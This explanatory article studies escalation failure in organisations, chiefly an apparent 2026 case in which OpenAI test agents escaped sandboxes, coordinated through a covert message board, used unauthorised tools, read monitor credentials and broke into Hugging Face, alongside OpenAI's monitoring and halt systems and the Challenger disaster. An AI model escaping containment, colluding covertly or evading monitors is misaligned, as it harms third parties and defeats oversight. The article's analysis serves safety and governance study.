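# Escalation failure in organisations: why staff who detect AI risks often cannot get decisions made

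## What escalation is and where it can fail

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it. For example, a nurse who doubts a dosage might call the consultant, or an engineer might wake a manager because a system is behaving oddly. An escalation failure occurs when someone inside an organisation notices a danger and no adequate decision follows in time. Investigators have found such failures behind accidents in space flight and aviation. The problem now also concerns frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their staff are often the first people able to see that a model is behaving dangerously.

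Escalation can also work. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, traced the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the cancellation as ordinary business, since users would not have liked the model. This was an easy case because safety and product quality both favoured cancelling the release, and cases are harder when heeding a warning means the company must give up something it wants.

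### Five steps from danger to response

Dividing the path from a danger to a response into five steps makes cases easier to compare. This division does not come from the safety literature. Suppose that an AI model under test connects to a computer outside the test boundary.

1. Noticing: a person or a monitoring program picks up the connection and recognises that it should not be there.
2. Reporting: whoever noticed it tells someone else, such as a team lead or the colleague on call.
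3. Relaying: the people who received the report pass it on until it reaches someone with the authority to act.
4. Deciding: that person stops the test, lets it run or asks for more evidence. While they wait for the evidence the test continues, so a postponement has the same effect as permission.
5. Acting: someone carries out the decision and checks that the test has really stopped.

A warning can be lost between any of these steps. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, described why employees who notice a danger may not report it. She said that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people quiet about safety concerns.

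In a large research operation, an order to stop a computer program may not take effect at once. This gap between deciding and acting is easier to overlook because stopping a program seems immediate. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job receives an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks before it produces output. Once Control Room marks the job as terminated, the software refuses its further requests. OpenAI put this critical safeguard in the software that runs the model because individual research programs are scattered and change often. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program has decided to intervene, so the figure excludes any hours lost in the first four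 steps.

Some cases involve fewer than five people. A researcher with the authority to halt her own test can notice a problem and act on it alone within a minute. A concern has more chances to stall when it must pass through more people, and much of the debate over remedies is about which handovers a company can safely remove.

### Neighbouring failures

From the outside, an escalation failure can look like several other organisational problems. In a hypothetical escalation failure, a tester finds that a new model can write working attack software. Her report sits in a shared folder over a busy weekend, and on Monday the executives release the model without having heard about her finding.

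Sometimes nobody notices the danger. A company might run every test it can think of, release a model, and learn months later from a customer that the model has a dangerous ability no employee had suspected. That company needs better testing rather than better reporting lines, because its staff had nothing to report.

A decision made on full information can also turn out badly. For example, executives might read a complete and accurate safety report and accept a risk that everyone involved considers very small, and the harm might still happen. In that case, the warning reached the executives and they considered it fairly.

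Deliberate concealment differs from escalation failure because it requires intent, as when a manager who knows that a model failed a safety test deletes the result before the committee meets. Investigators deal with concealment by finding the culprit, but an escalation failure may not have one.

Escalation failure is hardest to distinguish from an honest decision that turned out badly. A warning may reach the right person, who then rejects it. Whether that counts as an escalation failure depends on whether the rejection was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but anyone judging it afterwards already knows the outcome. Two careful investigators can also disagree about what counts as "adequate" or "in time".

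Escalation can fail without anyone concealing a risk, so a company that guards only against dishonest managers will miss such failures. Researchers who study organisations call one common explanation of disasters the "amoral calculator" model: managers weigh the cost of a safety rule against the profit from breaking it, and break it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is comfortable and usually wrong. It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and concludes that in all three, people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled through the proper processes. That fits Challenger and Boeing well but Three Mile Island less well, because by the paper's own account the important information there never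 reached anyone with the authority to use it. That kind of failure doesn't require dishonest managers either.

### Who does what inside an AI company

A frontier AI company makes a model in a training run, a long computation on a very large number of chips that gradually shapes the model's behaviour. Researchers design and supervise these runs. Evaluation teams use structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what the model can do or tends to do, and safety teams design the safeguards. Security staff protect the company's systems and watch for break-ins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires on-call staff around the clock for models above a certain level of capability. Staff in these roles are the most likely to notice a problem, but executives decide whether to release a model, advised by an internal safety committee and overseen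 by a board.

At OpenAI the committee is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company. Before a release that the framework covers, staff compile the test results into a report for the group. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group may recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or a designee, makes every final decision and may do so without the group's participation. The same leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

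At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. It became an independent oversight committee in September 2024, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024), and OpenAI (2025) lists major model releases among the matters it oversees. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. However, the board can only reverse decisions it knows about, and much of its information comes from the executives who made them.

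These rules date from April 2025 and may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, still gives roles to both the advisory group and the board committee. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

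Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar structure with different names. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that selects some of the directors. But both the board and the trust must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

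So at both companies the chief executive decides on releases, alone or with one colleague, and a tester's concern has to reach that level to delay a release. The route is at least written down, and a planned release leaves time to use it.

The rules for work already under way are less complete. A team that runs a test can normally stop it, but OpenAI's 2025 framework names nobody with the right to halt a test in progress. It has a fast track for emergencies, in which the advisory group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with the executives. The report still has to go through a committee, and an automated test can do a great deal before the committee meets.

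OpenAI has since added a quicker rule. It announced new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, a month after AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, automated monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes, the run stops. Because software raises the alert and the run stops by default, no executive has to agree before a warning takes effect. The monitor still has to recognise the danger, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the method has limits.

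Stopping a whole training run idles expensive machines and can delay the next product, so executives usually make that decision. OpenAI paused internal training during 2026, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where its policy does not require it. That freedom belongs to the company and gives no individual researcher the right to order a pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that written safety documentation should exist before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The ideal is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft.

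### The research on organisational disasters

Sociologists were studying warnings that did not lead to action long before AI companies existed. Barry Turner, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), traced large accidents to "failures of foresight", in which warning signs accumulate but people overlook them because of their culture's beliefs about hazards and how to avoid them. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in some technologies because the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, for example, a valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators could not form a correct picture of the reactor in time to act on it. Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, explained why the people closest to a hazard often fail to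 see the disaster coming. The high-reliability school, by contrast, began by observing that some organisations run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected.

They disagree about whether good organisation can prevent such disasters or only make them rarer. Famous accidents cannot settle this, because researchers choose to study them on the grounds that they ended badly and left thorough records. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own three cases have this limit, and that they show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster.

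The answer affects where a company should focus its effort. If Turner is right, someone usually has the decisive information before the accident, so better reporting and relaying can save lives. On Perrow's view, the trouble starts earlier, at noticing, because the people on the spot may not understand what they see until it is too late. A simpler system, or one that fails slowly enough for people to understand and respond, would then help more than clearer reporting lines.

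## How OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself. OpenAI's staff had already seen three signs that agents were escaping their restrictions, the first more than six weeks before the break-in, and each time the work carried on or soon resumed. The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, but most of it describes what the agents did, and only a few scattered sentences cover the staff's part.

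OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. The agents used a shared software store to leave each other messages, found ways onto the internet, and attacked outside systems to look for help with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and notices unauthorised internet access | 55 |
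| 27 June | On-call staff trace an alert to a test and advise that it need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | An outage leads responders to a compromised system | 15 |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | 13 |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 9 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved | 0 |

### Late May: a team sees the message board

On 12 May, an agent posted the first message on the board, asking others for a file it could not find. About two weeks later, around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using the board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

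OpenAI devotes one sentence of the report to this observation. It does not identify the team, say whether its members told anyone else, or describe any response. In June, agents were still getting onto the internet through the same software store.

The leaders who handled an outage in July did not know that the board existed, so the team's finding clearly had not reached them. The team may have kept it to itself, which would be a failure to report. A manager may have heard about it and told nobody, which would be a failure to relay it. Or someone with authority over the training runs may have heard, thought it unimportant and let the runs continue, which would be a failure of decision-making. Each explanation fits the published facts, and each would call for a different remedy.

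On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. According to a summary by Financial Express, OpenAI gives a more exact date for the discovery of the message board, 25 May. That agrees with the August report to within a day and would lengthen the delay to 56 days. Two of the other incidents reported have the same discovery date, so a single review of the agents' records may have turned up all three. If so, the people who first saw the messages may have been researchers collecting examples of odd behaviour, who had no reason to think of calling the security team.

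OpenAI therefore dates its discovery of the board to May, although the people in charge of incident response still had not heard of it in July. The September list treats one team's knowledge as the company's, but the difference mattered for stopping a test.

Agents in other training work used exposed Hugging Face credentials belonging to other people on 13 and 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May is connected to the later break-in. It does not say whether the team that noticed the internet access also saw which websites the agents were visiting. If the team did, someone could have warned Hugging Face well before July.

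### 27 June: on-call staff let the test continue

A month later, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Here escalation failed at the fourth step, deciding. The monitoring tool had detected the danger, and the responders had understood much of it.

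The on-call staff could easily have mistaken an alert about attack-like behaviour for a normal result, because ExploitGym measures whether a model can attack software and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards deliberately switched off. But they had also found agents passing messages and moving through the network, neither of which the test required. Stopping the evaluation would have been less disruptive than halting a training run, since a team can run an evaluation again later.

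They also had incomplete information. Agents had gained administrator control of the software store the day before, but OpenAI says responders found the evidence of this only on 5 July. A longer investigation in June might have found it.

OpenAI does not say whom the staff advised, whether that person had the authority to stop the test, or whether anyone more senior looked at the decision. Nor does it give the staff's reasons. It is also unclear whether they knew about the observation in May, which would have made the alert part of a pattern at least a month old. The timing may also have mattered, since 27 June was a Saturday and the next alert came on the Sunday of the American Independence Day weekend. OpenAI does not mention staffing, so this may be a coincidence.

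The decision to let the test continue did not remove the need to tell someone about the board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it.

### 5 to 7 July: the leaders repair the wrong problem

The agents' heavy use of the software store brought it down late on 4 July. Monitoring systems raised an alert the next day, and responders discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt version was running by the early hours of 6 July. That day OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw.

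People noticed a compromise, decided what to do and acted within about a day, which is prompt by the standards of ordinary computer security. However, they treated it as a software fault. OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

That phrase could describe two different failures. If the leaders did not know the board existed, the failure was in passing information up to them, since the team in May and the responders in June both knew about it. A later section examines how the division of labour can hide information in this way, which sociologists call structural secrecy. Alternatively, some leaders may have heard about the board without recognising the danger.

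The repair made the board harder to see. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the store cleared the messages as a side effect. The responders had preserved the old storage, though, so anyone who knew to look could probably still have found the messages.

OpenAI may have missed the signs partly because nobody was sure what kind of problem this was. The company now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. Financial Express reports that OpenAI admitted it had first viewed the July incident mainly as a security issue. A security engineer who finds a security flaw will want to fix it, but a researcher who studies model behaviour would be more likely to ask why the agents had been looking for one and whether their training had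 taught them to.

The researcher's question mattered because the model that later drove the break-in had been in training during the weeks when agents could use the board. After the rebuild, its agents found a new way to leave each other messages.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the report does not say who approved the restart. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, just under two days after the repairs, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

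### 11 to 20 July: OpenAI learns that its own agents did it

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The two organisations counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

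Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack at the time. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

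The discovery was partly luck. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, that alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have continued to see itself as just a customer of Hugging Face.

Even then, responders did not begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had missed. The gap between deciding and acting was much longer than the 35 seconds that OpenAI's later Control Room system is meant to achieve.

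### Would an earlier response have prevented the break-in?

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's statement. The company wrote only that the signals could have led to an earlier response. Whether an earlier response would have prevented the break-in depends on what OpenAI would have done.

In early July, OpenAI repaired the flaw that the agents had exploited in June, but the agents got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it off until someone understood the message board, this particular attack would very probably not have happened, because agents launched it while working on that test. They might have tried something similar later, during another task.

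Following up the messages found in May might have led OpenAI to review the research model's training while there was still time to change it. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as the run went on. In some tasks, the model also received rewards after using tools it was not supposed to use.

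OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible but calls for some caution, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour during its retrospective reviews, and an event is easier to catch after it has been studied.

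Paging the security team would also have been only a first step. An alert did reach responders on 27 June, and the test continued. The June alert was genuine, so the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted might have changed the outcome. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the system might not have put this one in that category.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a blog post summarising it on the same day. In the report, OpenAI writes that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it writes that they "should have", accepting that it ought to have responded earlier.

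Elsewhere in the blog post, OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This is close to an admission of escalation failure, and it is the best evidence that this case was one. Without this statement, an inquiry could describe the same events as a series of reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

Legal caution may explain the difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena the same week, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI also worked with outside lawyers throughout its response. But this is a guess, and two groups of writers could have chosen different words for no particular reason.

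News outlets were more critical of OpenAI than the company was of itself. Axios concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web called the company's verdict "careful" and thought the dates were the most interesting part of the report, since OpenAI had known in May that models were getting out.

The independent review does not settle what happened among the staff. Forlini points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. All three early signals came before then. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the May observation, the June advice and the leaders' ignorance in July. The company quoted its agents' reasoning at length in the blog post, but did not reproduce any messages between employees there or in the report.

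OpenAI presents the report as a technical document and says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the incident. In the report, OpenAI mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee only as reviewers of the investigation and the repairs, and does not say whether either body heard about the agents' behaviour before 20 July.

The law might not have required OpenAI to disclose the information either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most powerful general-purpose models, but according to The Next Web, the duty begins only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what their agents did. Such records would help explain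 the agents' actions, but they would not necessarily show who at the company had read an alert and decided to let a test continue.

### Employees who had warned about monitoring

The three signals concerned specific events. Some employees had raised a broader worry beforehand, and their warning went further up the company.

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported for The New York Times that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the version DT Next carried, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI then added no further security measures.

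The Times saw the messages, but it relies on unnamed employees for the claims that nothing changed afterwards and that executives brushed aside similar questions or acted on them too slowly. It does not name the executives who replied or date the emails. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, and discloses this to its readers.

If the account is right, people noticed the problem, reported it and relayed the warning, but the escalation failed at the decision. The reply that the Times describes is a clear case of production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, competition or budgets to keep work moving. The executives said that the schedule came first, and apparently did not argue that the monitoring was good enough.

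The employees' concern was also well founded. OpenAI confirmed in August that its monitors covered many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the evaluations involved in the break-in. The emails may not have been about those particular evaluations, but they were about the same weakness.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to move faster on security. Pointing to internal channels does not answer the complaint, because these employees had reached top executives without them.

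Employees also told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The formal process for releases, by contrast, gives him the final say. A warning about the security of the company's tests could therefore reach the people who normally made such decisions without reaching Altman.

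Outside researchers described similar trouble on the record. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, said that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports. It reached the right engineers after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, and they responded well. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, said that OpenAI at first objected to how they had demonstrated a break-in. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, but later apologised. OpenAI paid both groups and says it acted immediately on the flaws that outsiders reported. Neither flaw involved the agents, but Wardle's experience suggests that knowing the right person worked better than using the official programme.

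A Reuters investigation described further warnings. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that reported on the investigation, five unnamed people familiar with the matter said that security concerns had reached OpenAI's executives and board. These concerns were mostly about theft and leaks, because too many employees could read internal documents and much of the company's code sat in one shared repository. Another complaint, more relevant to the break-in, was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without anyone rigorously checking each change for security risks.

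OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared store does not hold its models' numerical parameters. Its spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said the company regularly checks the security of its internal tools and invests heavily in protection. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its live systems to security work in August. The Reuters account is weaker evidence about the break-in than the emails, because most of the warnings were about people stealing secrets, but it does suggest that the board had heard about security problems of some kind.

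In another incident earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. As Fortune describes the two statements, the denial does not fully address the allegation, which was about executives.

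That allegation is about what OpenAI told outsiders, so it does not show that anyone kept the wiki incident from the company's own leaders. OpenAI's account still helps explain the three missed signals. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before the Hugging Face break-in, and that it had considered the wiki incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already published. Staff therefore had a familiar category for such behaviour, and events in that category did not usually call for an emergency response. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 September, when OpenAI published its list of six incidents, it was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

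## Normalisation of deviance: how a warning sign becomes routine

Warnings like those at OpenAI can become familiar through what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because it has not yet led to disaster. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. By then, NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. A seal failed on that flight, and all seven astronauts died.

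### How Vaughan explains the launch

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, put much of the blame on managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known or should have known about the danger. They had neither reduced it promptly nor told senior shuttle officials.

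Vaughan closely studied the three most controversial rule violations that the commission had identified. She was surprised to find that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Waivers, for example, were a formal NASA procedure, though the commissioners had treated them as a reckless way of ignoring requirements.

Normalisation of deviance therefore differs from rule-breaking. The people responsible for the boosters followed the procedure for accepting a risk, and in doing so changed what counted as acceptable. Everyday use of the term is looser. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* also says that rule-breaking does not define it, but gives skipped checklists and silenced alarms as examples, which usually break a rule.

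Normalisation of deviance also differs from complacency, in which people stop looking for problems. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan describes NASA's engineers working out what had gone wrong and fixing it so that it would not happen again.

Vaughan doesn't see the managers as "amoral calculators" either. They believed the launch was safe, and for years most of the engineers had shared their confidence. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her argument that engineers and managers together developed a view of the situation that let them carry on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong.

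She describes a five-step cycle in which a signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next signal appears, the reviewers compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original design. The standard can therefore move far from that design even if each comparison is careful and honest.

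### The O-ring record, 1977 to 1985

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary backup, sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected any hot gas to touch the rings.

The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 ground test, when engineers filled a booster case with pressurised water and found that the joint opened slightly, although they had calculated that it would close. An opening joint could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not believe the movement would cause serious problems, and the design stayed the same.

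In November 1981, on the space shuttle's second flight, gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres). The reviews before the third flight did not mention the erosion.

By late 1982, Marshall's management had concluded from further tests that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. Marshall moved the joint into NASA's most serious category, for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so a headquarters official waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Managers at both organisations still described the second ring as a working backup after that.

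Damage returned in February 1984, this time in two joints, and NASA had to justify flying again. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on the basis of this margin, which was less than 6 per cent, and accepted that some erosion might occur.

The wording at later reviews can be followed in the Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*. The table gives a selection.

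| Launch | Damage found afterwards | What later reviews called it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Not mentioned at the next reviews |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded, by up to 0.040 inches | "Acceptable" |
| August 1984 | Two primary rings eroded; first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" |
| January 1985 | Gas past the primary ring in four joints; first heat damage to a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
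| April 1985 | A primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; backup ring eroded | "Closed" |
| August 1985 | Primary ring eroded by 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| November 1985 | Two primary rings eroded; gas past one of them | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

In March 1984 the reviewers at least compared the O-ring damage with a calculated limit, but by the autumn of 1985 they were comparing it with earlier damage. They added every damaged ring to the "experience base", so each one widened the range of damage they would accept next time.

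The January 1985 flight shows how one decision to accept a risk was used to support another. It was the coldest launch up to then, and Thiokol warned that low temperature made leaks more likely. Marshall's project office heard an 18-page analysis, but NASA headquarters got a single chart that left out the temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because the rings were exposed to gas only briefly and because there was a backup ring, although NASA had officially stopped relying on the backup two years before. It cited the March 1984 review as its authority.

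The April 1985 damage should have been harder to accept, since 0.171 inches was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol and Marshall attributed it to a weak leak test. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints, and at the pressure used on that joint, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Thiokol and Marshall raised the pressure, but the stronger air also blew holes in the putty that let gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage to the nozzle rings had already risen from 12 to 56 per cent after an earlier pressure increase, and it reached 88 per cent after this one. Witnesses from both organisations told the commission that they had known about this side effect. The safety test was now causing much of the damage, which probably made it seem better understood than it was.

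In response to the April damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which NASA used to mark a serious unresolved problem. He then waived it for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger. Mulloy understood a constraint as a requirement to present data on whether the latest damage was within past experience. When a commissioner suggested that his criteria for flying had loosened as the damage increased, he agreed.

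By then, some engineers no longer agreed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to his vice-president that the company's position on the joint had been mistaken and that a similar failure between two booster segments could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but in August it told NASA headquarters that flying was still safe. In December the company asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it", as Marshall had wanted old problems taken off the list.

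Vaughan's theory explains the years up to 1984 better than it explains those last months. Until then, people on both sides could sincerely think that they had measured the danger and found it small. By late 1985 a group of engineers had disagreed in writing, and an official was asking for an unsolved problem to be taken off the list. That may not have been amoral calculation, but it was closer to ordinary office pressure than to a shared belief that the joint was safe.

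### What 24 safe flights could prove

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that officials often treated a flight's safe return as an argument for accepting the same risk again.

Feynman also reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

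The 24 safe flights were only weak evidence for one estimate over the other. If each flight carries the same risk, the chance of 24 safe flights is the chance of one safe flight raised to the power of 24. That is 79 per cent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and 99.98 per cent at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The safe run was therefore only 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first launch should have given the managers' figure a 56 per cent chance of being right after the 24th flight.

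The run of safe flights also did not rule out a much higher risk. After 24 successes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 12 per cent, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine flights. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row to bring that bound down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to the managers' figure. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence. It made the whole record almost 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

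NASA had better evidence. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground from stray rockets, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people and that, for a crewed vehicle, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

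The damaged rings were also evidence, but a count of safe returns leaves them out. Of the 20 flights launched with the joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, three had heat damage in the joints between segments. All four flights launched at 63°F (17°C) or below had such damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol made this comparison. In discussions the night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no pattern on their own.

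Officials even cited the damage as evidence of safety. Gas had eroded one ring a third of the way to its centre, and in tests a ring failed only when it was cut all the way to the centre, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. An engineer would say that the bridge had no safety factor, because it was designed not to crack at all.

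Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA first planned to certify an engine only after two samples had run for twice the required time without failure. When turbine blades cracked, it set the limit at a running time at which a crack had already appeared. Later it counted only complete breaks as failures, not cracks, and Feynman wrote that "with this definition no engine has yet failed."

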